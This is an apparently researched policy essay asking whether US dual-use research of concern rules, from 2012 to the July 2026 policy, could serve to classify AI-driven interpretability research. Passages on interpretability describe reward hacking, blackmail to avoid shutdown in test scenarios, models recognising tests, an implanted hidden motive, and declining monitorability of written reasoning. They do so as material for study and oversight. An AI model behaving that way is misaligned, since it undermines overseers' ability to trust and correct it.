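# Dual-Use Research of Concern Rules as a Model for Classifying AI-Driven Interpretability Research

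## What are dual-use research rules, and why apply them to AI that studies AI?

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results can also do harm. Since 2012, the US government has had rules for the most worrying dual-use research in the life sciences, called dual-use research of concern (DURC). Most projects go ahead as usual, some need a review first, and under the newest US policy some get no federal money.

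Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, may soon need to be classified too. Some proposals for slowing AI down would restrict the use of AI to improve AI but exempt safety research. Interpretability could fit both categories, because it looks like safety research, but AI systems now do a good deal of it and their findings can also help developers build stronger models.

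### Dual use, biosafety and biosecurity

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "dual use". In export law, a dual-use item has both civil and military applications. In research policy, including the rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC), the phrase refers to a conflict between large benefits and large risks, whether or not the military is involved.

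Taken loosely, that second meaning covers almost everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of a kitchen knife, which people need every day and which is also used in at least half of knife crimes, though nobody would hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest also requiring that the technology could demonstrably cause large-scale harm through malice or negligence.

*High Risk Research* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes dual-use research of concern (DURC) as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to generate information, products or technologies that someone could misapply, posing a significant threat to public health and safety or national security. The word "reasonably" excludes far-fetched cases. Because the description includes information, a published paper can be the dangerous product even if no material leaves the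 laboratory.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts the standard example. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations modified the mousepox virus by adding a gene that affects the immune response. The modified virus killed even mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and if the same change worked in smallpox, it might defeat the smallpox vaccine. Publishing the study would make that possibility public. The Australian government nevertheless judged it safer to publish, in large part because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. The finding could warn researchers about the danger but might also help someone create it, and no editing could have fully separated the two uses.

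The mousepox case also shows the difference between biosafety, which concerns accidents, and biosecurity, which concerns deliberate harm, including theft, misuse and intentional release. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as the practices, controls and containment that reduce the risk of unintentional exposure, contamination or release. If a modified virus had escaped from the Australian laboratory, that would have been a biosafety failure. Better containment there would not stop a terrorist from applying the published method to smallpox, which would be a biosecurity failure. The US definition of biosecurity explicitly covers information as well as agents and toxins, so biosecurity is more relevant than biosafety to a field like interpretability, which mostly produces papers, code and data.

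### How interpretability works

A language model is a large calculation that uses weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. When a user types a sentence, the model turns each word or fragment of a word (a token) into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer performs a calculation on them and adds the result to them. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with every input. The model's internals are its weights and activations.

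Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can print its activations, but a list of several thousand decimals has no obvious meaning. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person can name, such as Russian text or an error in a computer program.

A single neuron, one of the small units inside a layer, is the simplest part of a model to examine. According to Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its current activation and adds the result to the running total that later layers use. When it fires, it therefore both indicates that something is present in the text and pushes the model's output in a particular direction.

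For years, much of the field thought individual neurons were a poor guide to how a network works, because many of them seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated features with the same ones. The usual remedy was to train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary that are easier to interpret.

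That account is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its best evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model used in much of the early work, made sense. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis about networks in general. Shone and Dunlap, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, take a similar view of language models. This disagreement matters for drafting rules because interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on their basic unit of study.

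Once researchers have an idea of what to look for, they can train a probe, a small classifier that detects whether some property is present in a model's activations. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training or testing by cheating instead of doing the task. It also reports probes that detect this signal in real time and efficiently enough to use at scale.

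A probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but researchers need an intervention to show that the model uses it. They change an activation and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model's second line compared his hunger to that of a starving rabbit. The researchers suspected that the model had already chosen "rabbit" by the line break, before writing the second line, so they shifted the activation there in a direction that represented "mouse". When the shift was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention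 worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, so it had not given the model a fully coherent new plan. Still, changing the activation at the line break altered a word that came several words later, which is good evidence of planning.

### When AI systems do the research

A person could read the examples, guess what a feature means, choose the intervention, and write up the result. In AI-driven interpretability, AI systems do some or all of these tasks, with varying degrees of human supervision. This work takes three main forms.

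The most routine task is labelling neurons. In November 2026 Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring model internals, released 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about seventy years of full-time work to review them all. A language model can look at the passages that make a neuron fire most strongly and write a short description. Shone and Dunlap built on such automated descriptions. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons relevant to a safety task, based on the descriptions, the passages and a further readout of each neuron's role. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods,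 although selecting them required no extra training.

A more ambitious approach is to train a model to put internal activity into words. The natural language autoencoder, developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a passage about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that passage and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The idea is that a passage good enough to rebuild the activation from must capture much of what the activation contained.

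The reward doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To keep the text in ordinary language, both copies first train on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, has written of the text leading up to each activation, and a penalty discourages drift from that starting point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result on a scale where 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect copy. The initial training alone reaches about 0.3 or 0.4. Full training reaches 0.6 to 0.8 and makes the explanations more informative. The researchers used this tool to create the "mouse" nudge. They took the verbaliser's text about the line break, replaced rabbits with mice and carrots with cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two outputs.

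The safety uses are easy to see. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in staged scenarios, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Good behaviour in such a test proves little if the model has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a case where the model's written reasoning showed no such recognition, but the verbaliser produced "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Similar signs appeared on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of conversations with real users who had agreed to the use of their data. These readings can't be checked directly against what the model took the situation to be, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether they change as expected. They found that rewriting a test to look more realistic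 reduced the signs that the model had recognised it.

The explanations can also be wrong. Given a text about a historical dynasty, a verbaliser may wrongly report that it mentions a particular king. Anyone can catch that error by rereading the text, but an invented motive is harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes across the explanations and seek confirmation by other methods before relying on them.

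AI agents go further, because they conduct the investigation themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some in a game with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of its small model Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. An agent had to work out the single motive behind them. Agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without access to the data that had implanted the motive. Agents without one succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder helped considerably, but agents using it still failed at least 85 per cent of the time on a toy problem designed to be solvable, so their reports need to be checked.

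*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and towards work that should help safety within 6 to 18 months. The team now wants to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in training and in deployment, and to trace its causes afterwards. Natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into text, already help with tracing causes, and Anthropic has used them to audit new models before release. They are much less suited to catching misaligned behaviour as it happens, because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation they read, which takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic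 Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues), giving up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for practical problems with measurable progress.

This shift makes interpretability more useful to overseers now. It also makes the field harder to distinguish from ordinary engineering, because a tool for finding out why a model misbehaves is useful to anyone who wants the model to work better.

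### Why an exemption needs a sorting rule

The proposals that raise this issue are motivated by the fear that AI development could run out of control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would monitor or ban research that moves general AI towards superintelligence and leave other research alone. These limits would apply no matter who does the research, so they would cover AI systems that improve AI as well as human teams that do so.

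Interpretability is a leading candidate for an exemption because oversight increasingly depends on it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word monitorability for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. For the past few years, one of the easiest ways to monitor models has been to read the reasoning they write out before they answer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and Lindsey gives evidence that reading the written reasoning is already becoming less effective. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When models write out less of their reasoning,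 overseers have to examine what happens inside them. Lindsey adds that investigators need the same tools after something has gone wrong, such as when a model has attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up a forbidden action. A ban on AI-driven research that included interpretability would take these tools away as they become necessary.

The case against a blanket exemption is that knowledge of how a model works can also help build a stronger one. The same natural language autoencoders provide a small example. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model was fixated on the user not being a native English speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Nobody would call that discovery dangerous,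 but finding bad data is a normal part of making a better model, and here researchers did it with an interpretability tool during a safety audit.

Calling a project "interpretability" therefore doesn't establish that it deserves an exemption, and neither do the researchers' good intentions, which were never in doubt in the mousepox case. A developer under a ban would also have a strong incentive to describe as much of its work as possible as interpretability. An exemption that is too broad would defeat the ban, but one that is too narrow would prevent the people the ban is supposed to help from learning how AI systems work. Somebody has to decide which projects qualify, using a rule that others can check.

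Automation makes this harder in a second way, because an agent that studies another model needs oversight of its own. AISI lists AI safety research among the high-stakes settings where agents already work and may make mistakes or attempt unauthorised actions. A reviewer can ask human researchers what they plan to do next, but an agent may not decide that until it is partway through the work, after the review is over.

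Life-science oversight has attempted this kind of sorting for more than a decade, and in July 2026 US policy moved from lists of named biological agents to a judgement of risk. Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed in 2023 that research on powerful generative AI should count as dual-use research of concern (DURC), pointing out that the usual definition is not limited to biology. They were mainly worried that users might do harm with language models, such as spreading disinformation or committing fraud. They also valued the DURC label partly as a symbol that would make politicians take generative AI seriously. If the label is used to grant exemptions from a ban, it must be precise enough to determine whether a particular laboratory may let a particular AI agent run a particular set of experiments, and to give the same result across laboratories.

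Whether the life-science method can classify interpretability research depends on two questions. The first is whether a procedure designed for pathogens can distinguish research that mainly helps with oversight from research that mainly makes models more capable. The second is where the procedure fails when the researcher is an AI system that produces experiments faster than any committee can read them.

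## How do life-science rules decide which research is restricted?

Since 2004, US officials and their advisers have worried about much the same risks, namely that an experiment might make a germ deadlier, easier to catch, or better able to evade a vaccine or drug. The rules have otherwise varied. Some versions covered only listed germs, while others covered any germ that an experiment might make dangerous enough. Earlier versions mostly led to a review, but under the current one a project can be refused. These choices determine how many projects a rule covers and how predictable the decisions are, and anyone writing a similar rule for interpretability would have to make them too.

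### The experiments of concern

This classification began as advice to the government. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after its committee's chair, Gerald Fink, identified seven types of experiment that should need approval before they start. These "experiments of concern" would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, make a germ resistant to useful antibiotics or antivirals, make it more virulent (or make a harmless one virulent), help it spread, change which species it can infect, help it escape diagnosis or detection, or turn it into a weapon. The list doesn't name specific germs, so a researcher working on any microbe would have to compare the planned experiment with the seven descriptions.

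The committee wanted existing bodies to do most of the reviewing. About 400 US institutions already had an Institutional Biosafety Committee, a local panel that oversees work with recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined from different sources). The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, an introduction to biosecurity, describes the proposal as a tiered system, with a new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity above the local committees.

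Fink's committee wanted scientists and government agencies to keep each other informed about emerging problems, and it did not propose any bans. The National Research Council contrasted this approach with "methods to identify and prohibit certain areas of research". The committee also thought that rules for American researchers alone would achieve little, because biological knowledge and tools had already spread around the world.

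### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government turned the idea into a rule in two steps. In March 2012 it told federal agencies to check the life-science research they fund or conduct for dual-use research of concern (DURC). In September 2014 it gave universities and other federally funded institutions a matching duty to check their own projects, starting a year later. Both policies had the same scope, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) sets out. A project came under them only if it met two conditions:

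- it directly used one of 15 listed agents or toxins, in a form that was not attenuated (weakened); and
- it produced, aimed to produce, or had a reasonable prospect of producing at least one of seven listed effects.

The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* mentions Ebola virus and avian influenza among the 15 agents. All 15 already came under the select agent regulations, which control who may possess, use or transfer especially dangerous germs and toxins. The list of seven effects revised Fink's seven experiments. It combined drug resistance with escape from detection, dropped weapon-making as a separate heading, and added two effects: making a host population more susceptible, and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

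A project that met both conditions went to the institutional review entity (IRE), a committee that judged whether the project also fitted the general definition of DURC. If it did, the institution and the funding agency agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, and the work could normally go ahead.

Before finishing the 2014 policy, officials asked the public about its scope and received 38 sets of comments from 27 organisations and individuals. One commenter proposed dropping the list of agents and keeping only the seven effects, so that any experiment likely to produce one of them would get a review, whatever the agent. The Office of Science and Technology Policy kept the list, explaining that this kind of review would be new to many institutions, so the policy should start with a well-defined subset of research. Of 18 comments on widening the scope, 11 preferred the proposed scope or a narrower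 one, and 8 warned that a wider one would hurt research. The office said it would reconsider the scope once institutions had some experience.

The list made the policy easy to apply. A biologist could quickly tell whether an experiment used one of the 15 listed agents, and two universities would give the same answer. But a list also leaves out whatever its drafters did not think of or did not consider dangerous enough. The mousepox experiment would have fallen outside both policies because mousepox was not one of the 15 agents, even though defeating a vaccine was one of the seven effects.

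### A separate track for pandemics

In October 2014, three weeks after the institutional policy came out, the White House paused new federal funding for a narrower group of experiments. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger property, and the pause covered those likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. Like the DURC policies, it listed the viruses by name. Earlier experiments with H5N1 bird flu had drawn attention to the danger of an accident as well as of misuse, because a virus that spreads easily between people could start a pandemic if it escaped.

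The January 2017 guidance for ending the pause instead described a type of germ. It defined a "potential pandemic pathogen" as a germ likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. Such a pathogen was "enhanced" if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. Reviewers could not look up whether a modified virus fit this description, so they had to predict how it would behave in a human population. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review on this basis in December 2017, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, lifted the pause.

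That left two sets of rules in force. The DURC policies started from a list of named agents and mainly addressed misuse, while the pandemic review started from a prediction about the experiment and largely addressed the risk of germs escaping. An experiment could fall under both or neither.

In May 2024 the White House combined the two in a single policy, due to take effect a year later. Category 1 covered DURC and still relied on a list of agents, though a much longer one. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and required a further review by the funding department. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a Science report reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, notes that more studies would need special review than before, although the rules were narrower than those proposed the previous year. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S.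 Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) lists seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, where federal money could not fund research in either category.

Universities spent the year preparing for the 2024 policy, but on 5 May 2025, one day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and told it to have agencies stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order defined this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin better at causing disease or at spreading. The definition included a list of outcomes much like those in the DURC policies, and covered only research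 that could have significant consequences for society. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

NIH acted within two days. It refused new applications for such research, withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy, and told grant holders to identify any current projects that might qualify. The University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) told researchers there that NIH began terminating or suspending projects in June 2025. The 120-day deadline for a replacement policy passed in early September 2025, but the policy did not come out until July 2026. For more than a year, researchers had to work out what the restriction covered from the order's short definition and NIH's notices.

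### What the July 2026 policy restricts

The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) gives 28 July as its release date. The policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The U.S. government presents it as "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective ones. The policy also adopts the kind of prohibition that Fink's committee avoided. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said its first principle is "that there are categories of research too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

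The U.S. government describes the policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The list of agents has gone. A biological agent is now any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin, natural or engineered, that can harm a living thing or damage food, water, equipment or natural resources. What remains is a list of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life);
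2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to a useful medicine or preventive treatment, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which species it infects, or which tissues;
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it; and
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

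These are nearly the same as the seven effects listed in 2012. By removing the list of agents and keeping the effects, the government has largely adopted the proposal it turned down in 2014. It has also added a condition about how serious the result could be.

The policy uses the seven outcomes to define two categories. Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of them and could result in significant negative societal consequences. Federal agencies may not fund it. Potential DGOF research "could potentially result in" at least one of them and could have the same kind of consequences. Agencies may fund it only after a national committee, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), has examined it to confirm it is not DGOF research. All other work with biological agents can continue as before, although researchers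 must still check it against the definitions.

The policy only partly defines how likely an outcome has to be. A project "has the potential" for an outcome if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it to occur "with a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that they consider technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. The policy attaches no number to "non-trivial", so a reviewer who takes it to mean 1 per cent and another who takes it to mean 20 per cent would disagree about many projects.

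The boundary between review and prohibition is even vaguer, because the policy doesn't define "substantial risk". On its web page *High-Risk Life Sciences Research Oversight*, ASPR (the part of HHS that prepares for health emergencies) defines DGOF research as work that seeks, achieves or has "the potential to result in" one of the outcomes. Under that wording, a non-trivial likelihood would be enough to prohibit a project, leaving the ITPRB hardly anything to review. The policy presumably takes precedence over a web page, but a researcher who reads both will not know how cautious to be.

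The word "achieves" causes a different difficulty, because nobody can know what an experiment will achieve before doing it. The mousepox team had not set out to defeat a vaccine. A careful reviewer might have put the chance of that result close to zero and approved the project. It would then have become DGOF research when the vaccinated mice died, if the result could also have had serious enough consequences. Because the category depends partly on results, the policy has to cover a project after approval as well as before it.

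Significant negative societal consequences are substantial harms to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example in the policy is a surge in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system. The harm can also come from an information hazard, meaning knowledge that is dangerous for people to have. Because the policy no longer lists agents, this condition has to exclude the ordinary work that the list used to exclude, such as research on a plant disease that does not affect harvests. But the condition requires only that an experiment "could" have such consequences. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh the potential benefit of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, but it does not explain how much benefit would offset a given harm.

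Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford University epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, thinks the policy leaves agencies too much discretion. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes his view that agencies could implement it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

The policy also restricts research based on where it takes place and who does it. Federal money may not fund life-science research in countries of concern, or research elsewhere abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. If research could pose a threat and takes place in a country with inadequate oversight, the agency must first assess the risk. The prohibition does not cover purely computational research unless it involves one of these countries, institutions or individuals.

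The policy's requirements depend on federal funding. An institution that takes federal life-science funds must evaluate all its life-science research, including privately funded projects, and report any DGOF or potential DGOF work to its main federal funder every year. A company with no federal funds has no such duty, but the government encourages it to adopt similar procedures and warns that failing to do so may affect its chances of federal funding later.

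### One flu study under both rules

List-based and risk-based rules can lead to very different decisions about the same study. Suppose a university team wants to know whether seasonal flu can become resistant to an experimental antiviral. The researchers grow the virus in cells with a small dose of the drug, collect the virus that survives, grow it with a slightly larger dose, and repeat this for several weeks. If a resistant virus appears, they read its genes to find the responsible mutations. Such tests are an ordinary part of developing an antiviral, since doctors need to know how quickly the drug might stop working.

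The study falls outside the 2012 policy because seasonal flu is not on the policy's list, even though the team is trying to produce drug resistance, which is one of the seven effects.

Under the 2026 policy, seasonal flu counts as a biological agent, and the team is arguably seeking the third outcome, resistance to a useful medicine. The study's classification therefore depends on whether a resistant seasonal flu could have significant negative societal consequences. The researchers can argue that it could not, because nobody is taking the drug yet, so resistance would deprive no patient of a treatment, and existing vaccines and drugs would still work. A sceptical reviewer can reply that millions of people may depend on the drug in five years, and that the team's paper will describe the mutations that defeat it. If the reviewer is right, the study looks like DGOF research and can get no federal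 money unless its value for developing the drug outweighs the risk. The study needs no special review if the researchers are right.

Small changes to the study change the answers again. The table's 2026 column gives the most likely readings, but an official could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Study | 2012 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Measure once whether the drug stops seasonal flu from growing | Not covered: the agent is not listed | Probably unrestricted: resistance is possible but unlikely in one short test |
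| Grow seasonal flu with rising doses to find resistance | Not covered: the agent is not listed | Unrestricted, reviewable or prohibited, depending on the consequences that reviewers foresee |
| Measure once whether the drug stops highly pathogenic bird flu from growing | Not covered: the agent is listed, but none of the seven effects is likely | Probably unrestricted, for the same reason as with seasonal flu |
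| Grow highly pathogenic bird flu with rising doses to find resistance | Covered: the institution reviews it and may approve it with safeguards | Probably prohibited unless the team redesigns it or its medical benefit outweighs the risk |

The 2012 policy gives a definite answer in every row, but it treats the search for resistance in seasonal flu the same as a routine drug test. The 2026 policy can distinguish between those two studies, although the team can no longer be sure of the answer before applying.

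About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The tuberculosis bacterium was never one of the 15 listed agents. The 2026 policy did not yet exist, so the pause followed the executive order's definition, which also had no list of agents.

### One proposal's path through the 2026 system

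Suppose the flu team suspects its study is potential DGOF research and decides to apply to NIH anyway. Before applying, the principal investigator, who leads the project, must decide whether either definition fits and confirm the decision in writing. Under the policy, investigators should consider several kinds of risk, including informational ones, so the team has to think about its future paper as well as its virus. If the investigator decided that neither definition fit, the written statement would be a negative attestation, and the proposal would go forward like any other unless somebody objected.

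The team's own institution then reviews the proposal. Its institutional review entity (IRE) must have at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to judge such work, and none of them may have a conflict of interest. The IRE and the investigator must write an initial risk-benefit analysis together before the proposal goes to NIH. A designated official at the university also certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.

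NIH then checks every proposal it is considering for funding, looking for restricted research that investigators and institutions have missed. If it is interested in the flu study, it asks the IRE and the investigator for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan can include tighter cybersecurity, limits on who may enter the laboratory, and a warning to journals before the team submits a manuscript. It must also change the experiment wherever necessary to keep it from becoming DGOF research. For example, the flu team might switch to a weakened laboratory strain that spreads poorly between people. The 2014 policy let a university carry out a worrying experiment if it managed the risk, but under the 2026 policy, safeguards alone cannot make DGOF research acceptable.

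Both documents then go to the ITPRB, a single government-wide body. Its members are to come from fields including microbiology, clinical medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. Intelligence agencies may also contribute information. The ITPRB should make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the material, "to the extent practicable". In a declared health or agricultural emergency, or where the research is critical to national security, senior officials can ask for a decision within 30 days if the potential benefits exceed the risks. NIH makes the final funding decision.

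If NIH funds the study, the IRE must check at least once a year that the team is following the plan and that the safeguards still fit the risk. The investigator must monitor the work between checks. If anything raises the risk that the work could become DGOF research, the team should stop and notify the IRE, the university's designated official and NIH, who decide whether the study needs a new plan or another review. If the work may already meet the definition of DGOF research, the team must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. This would apply, for example, if the drug-resistant flu also spread more easily than the original. The same deadline applies to projects that the ITPRB never saw.

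Most projects will never reach the ITPRB, because their investigators will have signed negative attestations. But agencies send the ITPRB the attestations for proposals they are considering, and it may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of the negative ones each year. The policy sets no minimum, so auditing none of them would also comply.

An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. These penalties can apply to deliberately signing a false negative attestation or to failing to recognise and report DGOF research that nobody had anticipated. Agencies may also treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. New grants and contracts must state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding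 the government. A false attestation could therefore expose a university to a fraud case as well as the loss of its grants.

These penalties give researchers a reason to report doubtful cases, since they lose only a few months by sending a harmless study for review but may lose five years of funding by wrongly signing a negative attestation. They might also drop studies near the boundary. The ASM, the main US society of microbiologists, fears a loss of useful work. Allen Segal, the ASM's chief strategy officer, argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should spend money on safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness".

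### Does the new system exist yet?

In early December 2026, much of this procedure may not yet be in place. The policy gave agencies 90 days from its approval, until 18 October 2026, to set up the ITPRB. It sets inconsistent deadlines for the guidance that will explain to institutions how to apply the definitions. One passage gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November, while another gives departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) commits the agency to the 120 days. Universities have 180 days to set up their IREs and appoint the responsible official.

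No public announcement of the ITPRB or of NIH's guidance was easy to find in early December. Either may still exist, since an agency can appoint a committee or circulate guidance without much publicity. NIH did publish a draft biosafety policy for comment in August 2026, but it covers the safe handling of biohazards in general and does not supply the missing instructions.

The delay prolongs the executive order's suspension, which continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a web page that tracks the changes, still listed all potential DGOF projects as paused in early September. The policy allows NIH to fund the flu team's study after a review, but without a working ITPRB, nobody would be able to carry out that review.

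## How well have the life-science rules worked?

The only hard case that is fully public involves two bird flu studies that came to light in 2011, before the US had a working policy on dual-use research. The government has released only a few totals for the reviews it has done since. Researchers have begun to test how well the rules' definitions sort real papers, but nobody seems to have properly measured the burden the rules impose.

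### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. They had probably caught it directly from infected birds, since the virus did not spread between people. Health officials feared that it might one day mutate to do so. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, investigated whether it could. Each produced a mutated virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu spreads among people. NIH funded both studies.

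Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the journals' editors saw that someone could use the results to make a weapon and gave the papers a special review. US officials then sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the kind of national board that Fink's committee had recommended. The board had no legal power over publication.

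In 2007 the NSABB proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research. It was still waiting for an official answer when the two papers arrived, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The question of misuse therefore reached the board only after the viruses existed and Fouchier had told a conference about them.

In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed. Its members thought the danger of misuse outweighed the likely benefits, such as better vaccines and better monitoring of wild birds for dangerous mutations. A secondary concern was that other laboratories might have accidents while repeating the work. Under the plan, authorised researchers would still get the full details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

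The board soon reconsidered the plan. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which lasted about a year. In February, after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that, at its meeting on 29 and 30 March, the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. Both studies appeared that year.

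The board attributed its reversal to new information. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012) mentions clearer manuscripts, advice from flu specialists, unpublished data on the disease and security information. The papers still raised dual-use concerns, but the new material "changed the board's risk-benefit calculation", according to the statement quoted in CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said his team had been able to explain that a key protein in circulating viruses needed very few mutations to support this kind of spread, which made the findings more useful to public health.

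Board member Ken Berns gave a less flattering explanation in *One Study, Two Paths*, saying "they couldn't make redaction work". No good international system existed for passing the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one.

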